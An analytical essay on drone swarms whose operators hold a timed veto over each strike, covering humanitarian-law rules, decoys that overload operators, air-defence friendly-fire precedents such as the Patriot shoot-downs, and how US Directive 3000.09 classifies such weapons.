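Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits one kind of grouping. When attackers bombard a city, town, village or other area with a similar concentration of civilians, they may not treat "a number of clearly separated and distinct military objectives" as a single one (quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law). The ICRC calls this area bombardment. The typical violation would be to shell a whole district because it contains a barracks, a depot and a radar.

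Twenty drones that each hit one identified truck don't obviously violate this rule, even if one person approved all the strikes at once, because each drone attacks a separate objective and the street between the trucks stays intact. The case is harder when the screen describes a wave as "20 vehicles, east side of town" and nobody has examined the vehicles separately. A critic could say that the operator treated them as a single objective, and a defender could answer that each drone still attacked a separate vehicle. The rule's wording doesn't settle whether the grouping has to occur in the decision or in where the explosives land.

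Article 51(4)(a), as quoted in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, also prohibits attacks "not directed at a specific military objective". When a commander approves a rule such as "any launcher on this road until noon", there may be no specific objective yet. The swarm selects one later, so the lawfulness of the attack depends heavily on how well the classifier works in that place.

Lawyers also disagree about whether to judge proportionality for each strike or for the whole batch. The proportionality rule prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose 19 strikes in a batch of 20 endanger no civilians, but the twentieth, on a supply truck, would probably kill ten. That strike looks excessive when judged alone, but ten deaths might look acceptable when weighed against the advantage of hitting all 20 military targets.

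The legal magazine *JUSTICE* quotes an observation that attacking states generally prefer to assess proportionality for a campaign as a whole. When they ratified the Protocol, about ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared that the relevant advantage is that of the attack "considered as a whole", according to Chatham House's *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018). The United States and Israel, which have not joined the Protocol, have made similar statements.

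Chatham House proposes a test that would prevent much of the abuse. Strikes on different targets count together only if the advantage of hitting one depends at least partly on hitting the others. Attacks on several anti-aircraft sites can pass, because destroying one may achieve little while the rest still work. Twenty supply trucks on different roads would normally fail, since each loss hurts the enemy by itself. The trucks do not count together just because the software put them in one batch or they appeared in the same minute. The attacker must also assess harm and advantage over the same set of strikes, and each strike must still be aimed at a military objective.

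Counting strikes separately can also favour the attacker. A swarm might make 180 strikes in an hour, each expected to kill one bystander and each just within the legal limit. In the Kupreškić case in 2000, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in this grey area might be unlawful because of their cumulative harm. Chatham House finds little support for this, since it would make a series of lawful attacks unlawful when added together. It suggests asking instead whether the attacker took the required precautions, which a commander who approved all 180 strikes at once may find hard to show.

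### Barrages and strike packages

Defenders of batch approval can point out that commanders have long approved many strikes in one decision. An artillery commander approves a barrage, not each shell, and an air commander approves a package of aircraft with many targets. Chatham House cites a well-known legal commentary by Bothe, Partsch and Solf that defines an attack as the coordinated violence of a formation in an operation, not each soldier's individual acts. A swarm under one commander resembles such a formation. It may also do less harm than a barrage, which hits the bus on the road as well as the launcher.

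The usual reply is that people decide where a barrage or a strike package goes, while a swarm may pick its targets after the approval. Planners of an air strike can argue over each building beforehand, but people who approve a rule for selecting targets have no list to argue over.

Approving many engagements in one decision isn't new. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago, and The Straits Times reports that crews can fire it in salvoes in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on. How much the software decides depends on the size of the area, the time allowed and what else is in it. A two-hour search of a town leaves far more room for a fatal mistake than a salvo at a tank column.

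Recent systems seem to leave more decisions to software. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes Chinese state television footage in which a system called Atlas picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets, then sent drones after it. One of Atlas's own command vehicles can reportedly manage up to 96 drones. Nobody outside China has verified these claims.

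The Russian drone mentioned earlier, which reportedly chose its own target and killed three people, shows what can happen when the area contains civilians. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian investigators believe operators sent it towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and that it most likely picked propane tanks there as its target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it crashed into a wall and that the debris killed the three people. If both accounts are right, the people who launched it chose the neighbourhood and perhaps a type of object, but not the specific target.

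A commander could keep the rule and still require the swarm to announce each target it picks, with a veto window for each. This answers the objection about targets chosen after approval, but the operator would then have as many announcements to review as without batch approval.

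## Decoys that use up the operator's time

The number of announcements depends on how many objects look like targets, and an enemy can add more cheaply. A wooden copy of a rocket launcher takes up the operator's time just as a real one does.

Armies mostly use decoys to make an enemy waste weapons. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Ukraine had put out wooden replicas of rocket launchers that looked real to Russian drone cameras. Within a few weeks, the replicas drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, according to a senior Ukrainian official, who had an interest in making the decoys look effective.

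Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, describe a different effect in computer security, in which an attacker sends so many feints that the people watching the alerts run out of attention and overlook the real attack. *RADAMS* (2021) distinguishes these feints from ones that exploit a weakness in the detection software. A decoy uses up a drone operator's time as soon as he starts to look at it, even if he then vetoes the strike, so it doesn't have to fool him until the missile is on its way, as a decoy meant to waste a missile does.

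Wrecks can use up the operator's time as decoys do, even if nobody intends it. Haun (2019), who flew an A-10 attack aircraft in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, mentions in *Attacking Fielded Forces* derelict vehicles that aircraft had struck several times. A swarm that announced old wrecks as targets would keep its operator busy reviewing them, and every successful strike would leave another wreck.

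### What decoys do to the queue

In the running example, the swarm sends 180 announcements an hour, of which about 3.6 are wrongful. Suppose it now also announces decoys, and the operator needs 10 seconds for each, as for anything else. One decoy for each ordinary announcement doubles the load. The queue formula then gives these results:

| Decoys per ordinary announcement | Load | Unreviewed share | Ordinary announcements unreviewed, per hour | Wrongful strikes per hour |
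|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10% | 18 | 1.4 |
| One | 1 | 25% | 45 | 1.8 |
| Three | 2 | 52% | 93 | 2.4 |

The last column again assumes 70% for recognition and 95% for objections that take effect. The swarm mistakes farm trucks for military ones equally often in the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row about one more of these mistakes an hour ends in a strike, which harms whoever is in or near the truck.

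The table leaves out strikes on decoys. With three decoys per ordinary announcement, about 280 of these strikes would go ahead unreviewed each hour. If one decoy in 50 stands close to people, five or six of those strikes would endanger someone while destroying only a wooden decoy.

Decoys also make wrongful announcements rarer, from one in 50 to one in 200 in the bottom row. People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, so the operator would probably recognise fewer than 70% of the errors. If he vetoes 70% of the decoys he reviews, he stops about a quarter of all announced strikes. A commander might take this high veto rate as proof that the veto works, although two thirds of the wrongful strikes go ahead.

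The effect of decoys depends largely on how quickly the operator can dismiss them. If he needs only 3 seconds for each, one decoy per ordinary announcement raises the load to 0.65 and the unreviewed share to about 12%. A clear picture therefore helps against crude decoys.

### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

There is more historical evidence of how many decoys people struck than of how much time they spent on them. In Kosovo, NATO's assessment found 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes, according to *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) by Rebecca Grant, who had been a consultant to the US Air Force on the campaign. The Independent reported that NATO examined 181 claimed strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, attributed nine to decoys and could not confirm another 60. Decoys therefore account for 5% of these claims, or 38% if all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, which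 is unlikely.

Others thought that decoys had worked much better. Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* quoted a former alliance commander's remark that NATO "hit a lot of dummy and deception targets". A Serbian general admitted to losing only 13 tanks, while NATO counted 93 hit. NATO's survey team couldn't settle the dispute from the wreckage, because the Serbs had time to remove damaged vehicles before the team arrived.

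Haun writes that the decoys were meant to absorb "the attention and bombs" of NATO's airmen. Pilots often did not worry much about telling decoys from real targets. They struck whatever they found, and if it disappeared, it had probably been a decoy. Haun defends this approach by arguing that targets were rare and weapons plentiful.

A swarm that proceeds by default follows much the same policy of striking possible decoys without first ruling them out. That makes sense if the worst possible mistake is a wasted bomb. But an operator who has stopped checking whether a vehicle is a decoy may also stop checking whether it is civilian, such as a tractor. NATO's pilots still had to check for civilian vehicles because NATO's rules put them off limits.

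One of Haun's own strikes endangered civilians because he was wrong about the target, though no decoy was involved. From tank tracks, earthworks and intelligence reports, he inferred that a barn near the village of Viti hid Serbian armour, and NATO's air operations centre gave him permission to attack it. The Serbs had left the day before, and the couple who owned the farm had moved their tractor, their car and 60 sheep into the barn. The couple were in the attached house when the first bomb hit, and they escaped into the woods. Haun believed the attack had succeeded until he visited the farm 11 years later.

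Russia has used decoys on a far larger scale. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* reported in November 2024 on a Russian plan to launch armed drones among dozens of decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam. Radar could not distinguish the armed drones from the decoys. Two people the agency interviewed said decoys by then made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine, and one of them said a single factory was building about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, said Russia uses the decoys "to scatter our attention."

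The share of decoys seems to have fallen since. Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) counts 54,538 launches in 2025 and estimates that 59% were strike drones, which leaves about 41% for decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) puts decoys at 30% to 40% in May 2026. In the last full week of November 2026, jet-powered strike drones made up nearly 60% of more than 1,900 launches, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. That leaves only about 40% for decoys and propeller-driven strike drones combined.

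Large attacks usually contain a higher proportion of decoys. On the night of 5 December 2025, about 350 of 653 drones were decoys, or roughly 1.2 decoys for each strike drone. At that ratio, the load in the running example would be about 1.1, and 28% of announcements would go unreviewed.

It is hard to say how much the decoys distracted the defenders. Only 9% of the drones hit something that night, whereas Anokhin gives hit rates of 40% to 50% for attacks by 100 to 200 drones. If decoys overwhelmed the defenders, larger attacks should have higher hit rates. But some of the large attacks flew deep into Ukraine, where targets are harder to hit than those near the front or the border. Anokhin also thinks large attacks mainly serve to exhaust the air defences so that missiles can get through.

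Ukraine's defenders also differ from an operator with a veto over an attacking swarm. They can't risk letting anything through, so they try to stop every drone on the radar. (Saturation is one reason air defences have automatic modes.) If they choose wrongly, they usually waste an interceptor, whereas an operator who fails to veto a wrong target may let the swarm hit a bus.

### Proceed or hold

When decoys saturate the operator, the timeout default determines the outcome of a large share of engagements. With three decoys per ordinary announcement, 93 ordinary engagements an hour time out. If the system proceeds by default, it carries out all 93 without review, and about two of them are wrongful. If it holds, it prevents those two strikes but also forgoes 91 lawful ones, about half of the attack.

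By this count, holding is better if a wrongful strike matters more than about 50 times as much as a lawful one. The number of decoys doesn't change that threshold, because the proportion of errors among unreviewed engagements is the same whether there are 18 or 93.

But decoys also weaken the case for proceeding by default, because the swarm would use up most of its drones on them. Of the 373 unreviewed strikes an hour, only 91, or about one in four, would hit a lawful target worth hitting. Haun's argument for striking everything relied on plentiful weapons, and he warns that decoys may matter more when an air force depends on a limited number of expensive ones.

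The enemy has a reason to use decoys whether the system holds fire or strikes by default when the operator runs out of time. If it holds fire, decoys protect the real launchers. If it strikes, decoys use up the drones, and each strike on a bus gives the enemy footage to broadcast. Keeping the default secret makes the enemy less certain which benefit to expect, but doesn't remove its reason to use decoys.

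### Design responses and their weaknesses

The swarm could automatically slow its announcements when the queue gets long. If it returns to three a minute, the rate before the decoys appeared, the load falls back to 0.5 and the unreviewed share to 10%. But with three decoys per ordinary announcement, only 45 of the 180 announcements an hour are ordinary. The attack shrinks by three quarters, and some launchers will drive away before the swarm announces them.

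Filtering out decoys before the swarm announces them would avoid much of this loss. Suppose a filter discards 80% of the decoys and wrongly discards 5% of everything else. The load falls from 2 to about 0.8, and the unreviewed share from 52% to 18%. But the decoys that get past the filter are probably the most convincing. If the operator needs 20 seconds for each of those, the load rises back above 1. The filter must also cancel the strike on whatever it discards, not just hide the announcement.

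The evidence is mixed on whether such a filter could work. Ihnat told Associated Press in 2024 that his forces had "no way of identifying the exact target during flight". But Interfax-Ukraine's *Occupiers increase drone attacks using decoys*, which covers a night in July 2025 with 728 drones, says that defenders usually identify decoys and then suppress them by jamming. The categories of decoy and attack drone also overlap. Some decoys can carry explosives, as Ihnat says in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. And Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that attack drones have carried mock-up missiles, which a Ukrainian defence adviser says are partly meant to draw interceptor units' attention.

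An enemy will also change its decoys once a filter recognises them. Haun recalls that in Kosovo the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. A filter that did well in last month's exercise may therefore do badly today, and the operator would notice only that he was busier.

A third option is to cap the number of open announcements. With a cap of three, a 30-second window and reviews of exactly 10 seconds, the operator can review every announcement in time. But he works without a pause, and decoys still take up three quarters of the places. He would get through 90 ordinary announcements an hour, half the original number. A single 28-second review would leave almost no time for the other two open announcements.

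Huang and Zhu propose something similar for computer security, where the software periodically highlights selected alerts so that the others don't distract the operator. Their numerical results suggest that this reduces the risk. In a veto system, it would help only if the countdowns stopped for the announcements the software doesn't highlight.

Finally, the system could hold fire by default in populated areas and strike by default elsewhere. Suppose a quarter of the 720 announcements an hour come from a town. If the operator reviews only those, his load is 0.5, and the 10% he misses don't lead to strikes. The other 540 lead to strikes without review. If errors are spread evenly, about 2.7 strikes an hour outside the town would be wrongful, perhaps on a shepherd's truck or a family on the road. The rule also relies on a map that may not show a new refugee camp, and it gives the enemy a reason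 to move its real launchers into the town, where a mistake would kill more people.

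## Precedents in air and missile defence

Air defence crews supervised automatic firing systems long before anyone proposed a veto window for drone swarms. They needed these systems because missiles can arrive too fast, or in too large a number, for a person to approve each shot. People who defend autonomous weapons often cite these systems as a precedent.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) names three US systems that, under defined conditions, can select and attack targets without a human. Patriot is an army system of radars, launchers and control vans that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles on many US warships. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) lists similar weapons from other countries, including the Russian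 AK-630M naval gun, over dozens of pages.

### Modes and stop controls

A Patriot battery has two engagement modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. These modes correspond to management by consent and management by exception, and MIT OpenCourseWare slides (2004) label them that way. In either mode, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

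A U.S. Army manual (2016) describes a separate choice between automatic and manual identification. A crew could therefore approve every shot and still let the computer decide what is hostile.

Commanders also set rules for when a crew may fire. UPI (2003) lists three. Under "weapons tight", the crew may fire only at aircraft that the system has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

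A Patriot crew sees symbols on a radar screen, which the software sorts into unknown, friendly and hostile. A swarm operator may be better informed, because a camera can show the target itself. But the operator may have to work alone, whereas the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes a battalion command post with a tactical director, an assistant, and a panel that shows the status of every battery.

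The time available for a veto varies widely. The MIT slides give flight times of three to seven minutes for two Iraqi missiles, though some of that passes before the radar detects them. Phalanx fires at very short range. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, which is too short for a ten-second review. The crew controls the gun mainly by deciding when to put it in automatic mode, and can order it to hold fire if friendly aircraft approach.

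With Aegis, the crew can decide on each shot or let the system fire at anything that meets criteria they have set in advance. They can stop an engagement in several ways, including "cease fire", which lets missiles already in flight continue, and "hold fire", an emergency order that includes destroying them. The difference matters for a swarm too, because a veto that blocks only new attacks would not stop drones already diving.

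### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The fullest official account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be heading straight for them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio signal, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched. ARI's figure of less than ten seconds, mentioned earlier, doesn't fit this account, and the British inquiry is the better source.

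Several faults contributed to the mistake. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched those criteria as it began its descent. The aircraft's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture.

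A minute is six times the review time in the running example, but it didn't help because the crew had no independent evidence. The classification and the missing IFF reply both pointed to a missile, and the crew had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Waiting might have worked better, since the inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

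Sources disagree about which mode the Patriot battery was in. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that it was in a semi-autonomous mode and needed human approval for each shot. Hawley's account implies that it was in automatic mode, and the MIT slides say that people believed both of that spring's shoot-downs happened in that mode. The British summary says that "the Patriot crew launched the missile", and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes soldiers who fired on the computer's recommendation. The crew therefore probably had to act to launch the missile, in which case they wrongly approved a shot rather than failing to veto one.

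US Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby. Hawley says they apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, so the commanders had added a consent step to a system that otherwise fired unless someone vetoed it.

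On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, but he either didn't know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired automatically. The missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier.

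Central Command's summary differs from Hawley's account of what the radar detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and the command post all mistook the jet for a missile, and that their matching reports made each of them more confident. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says there was no missile. When the interceptor's seeker searched for one, it detected the jet.

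Once the launchers were ready, the crew could have stopped the attack only by vetoing it or aborting the missiles in flight. White radioed that he saw two launches, and the missiles reached him less than ten seconds later, according to interviews with his father cited in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In that time, someone would have had to doubt a track that three sites had confirmed. An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't ended the engagement. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted, though it found in its summary that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status.

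A swarm could fail in the same way. Suppose an operator pauses all strikes, 12 veto windows expire during the pause, and he then ends it to get the drones ready. If the software treats the expired windows as permission, all 12 strikes begin at once. The software should instead announce the strikes again.

### Training and unwarranted trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's defence against missiles in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight intercepts as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But it found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That protocol suits a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

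By Hawley's count, Patriot made only 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) shot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot wrongly shot down about one in 20,000. The error rate per engagement matters more for a veto, because the operator sees only the targets that the machine proposes to attack. A crew that trusted Patriot because it almost never fired on friendly aircraft would have badly underestimated the chance that any given engagement was a mistake.

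There had been warnings. The AI Incident Database reproduces an account by a reporter named Riggs, who described Patriot screens showing missiles that didn't exist or were really friendly aircraft. He saw a technician from Patriot's manufacturer run into one command post shouting, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The Board was also puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the poor IFF performance seen in many exercises.

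Hawley traces the trust in Patriot to the 1991 Gulf War. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and early Army guidance told crews not to use that mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was pleased with the results. It later reduced its crews' experience and training. Instruction relied heavily on what an Army board later called "rote drills", which taught operators to follow a procedure more than to question what the screen showed.

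Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He says officials considered the requirement for "positive human control" met when little more than "a warm body" sat at the controls.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) describes changes the Army made to Patriot, with better radio links and software that classifies aircraft more accurately. Instructors also began teaching crews how to question the system's identifications. But Hawley reports that by 2017 training was not much longer and crews still made similar errors in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

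After the second incident, the Air Force took the simpler step of barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This replaced management by exception with management by consent. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, so in Hawley's view the rule removed Patriot from the defence. No more missiles came, and the rule was never tested against an attack.

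### When people decide to fire

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the case alongside the Patriot incidents. Vincennes had the Aegis combat system, but its captain made the decision to fire. He had less than four minutes to decide after he first considered the aircraft a possible threat.

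The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, while Aegis correctly showed it climbing. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how they read the data. Trusting the Aegis data would have saved the passengers in this case.

People still shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake. In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Houthi forces had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the ship's group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that investigators called the decision to fire "neither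 reasonable nor prudent" and found that no mechanical failure had contributed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group.

Gettysburg's crew also had the means to stop. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A second missile narrowly missed another friendly jet. The crew tracked a third jet but didn't fire at it, Task & Purpose reports.

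| Incident | What people did | Veto or required action |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain authorised the shot | Required action |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew launched after about a minute | Probably required action |
| F/A-18 in Iraq, 2003 | The director ordered launchers to ready, and the system fired | Veto, after a required action |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship's captain decided to fire | Required action |

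These cases show that human approval doesn't guarantee a correct reading of the data, as the approval experiments also suggested. They don't show that vetoes are safer, even though required actions outnumber vetoes in the table. Crews may have approved more engagements than they supervised in automatic mode, and nobody has published how many wrongful shots each arrangement prevented.

### The argument from precedent

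The case for accepting veto-window swarms on the strength of this history goes roughly as follows:

1. Armed forces have used supervised automatic fire for decades, and people generally accept it.
2. A swarm with a veto window is supervised in the same way.
3. So a swarm with a veto window is acceptable too.

CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, says that the US military has used weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades. But its examples include heat-seeking missiles and satellite-guided bombs, which mostly steer themselves to a target that a person has chosen. The accepted practice of supervised automatic fire seems much narrower. Such fire is used mainly against missiles and rockets, and after 2003 the US military withdrew much of Patriot's authority to fire automatically.

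The second premise is weaker, because supervision depends partly on what the weapon attacks and where, even if a swarm operator has the same button as a Patriot operator.

An incoming missile has nobody aboard, and its speed and path usually identify it. Firing at a false track in an empty sky wastes an interceptor. The Patriot deaths occurred when the system mistook a piloted aircraft for a missile. Nearly every mistake by a swarm that hunts vehicles could be of this kind, because trucks move much alike and a moving truck always has people in or near it.

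An air defence crew also guards a known place. It can learn the regular traffic, and planners can keep friendly aircraft away, which is why the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. A swarm searches places where its operator may never have observed normal activity, and commanders cannot assign a safe corridor to every civilian there, such as a farmer going to his field.

How accurate the classifier must be also depends on the proportion of civilians. Suppose again that one truck in 20 on a road is military, and that the classifier recognises 90% of those. To keep wrongful announcements down to one in 50, it could mislabel only about one civilian truck in 1,000. The classifier in the earlier example mislabelled one in ten. Air defences have the same problem when there are many airliners or friendly jets in the sky, and their worst mistakes have happened in those conditions.

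Missile defence may differ most from drone swarm attacks in how necessary it is to fire immediately. Patriot's 11 engagements in Iraq included nine against ballistic missiles and killed three friendly airmen. If each missile would have killed even one person, never firing would have led to more deaths than firing every time. That can justify automatic fire despite a very high error rate, though better identification might also have prevented the airmen's deaths. Someone attacking a supply truck with drones can usually wait, or let it go, without anyone on their own side dying in the next minute.

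A swarm also runs the same software on many weapons. Scharre points out that people tend to make different mistakes, whereas identical machines can all fail in the same way at once. In the F/A-18 case, matching reports from two batteries looked like confirmation, and matching reports from three drones could too. Suppose each drone mislabels one farm truck in ten as military. If their errors are independent, all three will mislabel the same truck only once in 1,000 times, but this may rise to once in ten if they share a classifier and view the truck from the same side.

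A stop control also helps less when nobody understands what is going wrong. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and more than two hours to discover that another was stuck open. A Patriot crew has its launchers nearby, but a swarm operator may have to find a fault shared by 30 drones over a jammed radio link.

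The record of air defence can't show that a veto-window swarm is acceptable, because the conditions that make automatic fire tolerable in air defence are mostly missing when a swarm operates over a road or a town. This doesn't mean that such a swarm is unacceptable.

### Ships at sea and enemy radars

A defender of the argument can reply that these differences don't match the distinction between defence and attack. A swarm attacking warships in open water would meet few civilians, and a destroyer doesn't look much like a fishing boat. The commander could limit the attack to a small area and clear it of friendly ships. Such an attack might resemble missile defence more than it does a hunt for trucks.

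This reply has some merit, but Vincennes was at sea when it shot down an airliner, so the commander would need an empty stretch of water. Attacking a ship also kills the people aboard, and the attacker can usually wait, since a warship is too slow to disappear in 30 seconds. The setting where automatic attack is most defensible therefore also leaves the most time for human consent.

Attacks on enemy radars are another possible precedent. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Harpy-type loitering munitions among the long-established systems with autonomous functions. They search for radar signals and dive at the source, so they are a precedent for attack as well as defence. A radar signal is much more distinctive than the outline of a truck, but it may not show whose radar it is. NBC News reports that two days after the Tornado incident, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery because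 he believed its radar had targeted him. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

CNAS also gives an example of an attack on land. The US Army designed a missile to release submunitions over a group of vehicles, where each submunition would search for its own armoured target. Nobody could veto a submunition's choice, but a person had already picked the group. This is closer to batch approval than to releasing a swarm that searches for hours.

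### Defence against drone swarms

The precedent best fits defence against other drones. In 2021, General John Murray, who then led the US Army Futures Command, questioned whether any human could keep up with the decisions needed to stop a drone swarm. For example, if 50 drones arrive within two minutes and each approval takes 10 seconds, one person can approve only 12 shots in that time.

Policy and design have since allowed for automatic fire in air and missile defence. The 2023 US directive exempts some supervised local-defence systems from its extra review, and ARI's proposed five-second delay would not apply to defences against incoming munitions. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, described earlier, goes further because its design doesn't require approval for each shot. There is less agreement on what such a defence should do when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

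In the Gettysburg incident, the F/A-18's crew at first thought the ship's missile was aimed at an attack drone they had also been looking for. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aviators survived. The Kuwaiti incident suggests how easily defenders lose track of friendly aircraft in a mixed attack. It is no evidence against automatic ground fire, however, because Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* points to a piloted Kuwaiti fighter.

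One solution is to allow automatic fire only at objects that fly too slowly to be jets, and to require consent for everything else. This would protect friendly jets from automatic fire, as long as the system measured their speed correctly. It wouldn't have prevented the Gettysburg shoot-down, because a person decided to fire. The rule would work well against slow, propeller-driven drones, but Russia also uses jet-powered attack drones, which fly at speeds closer to those of piloted aircraft. A defender who raises the speed limit to include them has to rely more on IFF, which failed in the Tornado shoot-down.

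## How US policy and the UN talks classify such a swarm

US policy also separates automatic fire in defence from automatic fire in attack. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of what is now the Department of War. In January 2023, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive sets out which weapons senior officials must approve and what they must check first, but neither version bans autonomous weapons.

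### Autonomous, supervised or semi-autonomous

Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs. The 2012 version used the term "human-supervised", but the definition has hardly changed. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

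In the running example, the operator switches the swarm on, and its software picks out trucks. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, so the swarm has selected a truck before the announcement reaches the screen. If nobody objects, the swarm attacks. It is therefore autonomous, even if the operator carefully reviews every announcement, because the directive's definition of autonomy depends on what the weapon can do without him. Since he can stop each strike, the swarm is also operator-supervised.

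The swarm would also have been autonomous under the 2012 version, which defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. A defender of veto windows could have argued that an operator who studies a truck and lets the strike go ahead has made that determination himself, but the swarm could still attack while he was asleep.

The timeout default matters more than the wording. A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, rank them and show them to the operator, as long as he keeps control over which ones it engages. The categories then work out as follows:

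| Scheme | Category in the 2023 directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator clicks on each truck, and the drones attack it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The swarm proposes trucks and holds unless the operator approves | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The swarm announces trucks and proceeds unless the operator vetoes | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The swarm holds in towns and proceeds elsewhere | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
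| The swarm guards a manned base and proceeds against incoming drones unless the operator vetoes | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

A swarm that hunts trucks therefore needs senior review only if it attacks by default when the countdown ends. This gives a manufacturer in a hurry a reason to make the swarm hold fire by default, which is safer.

The manufacturer could also sell a swarm that holds but include a setting that makes it proceed. The directive partly addresses this. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation, and commanders in the field need specific approval to modify a weapon to operate outside the exemptions.

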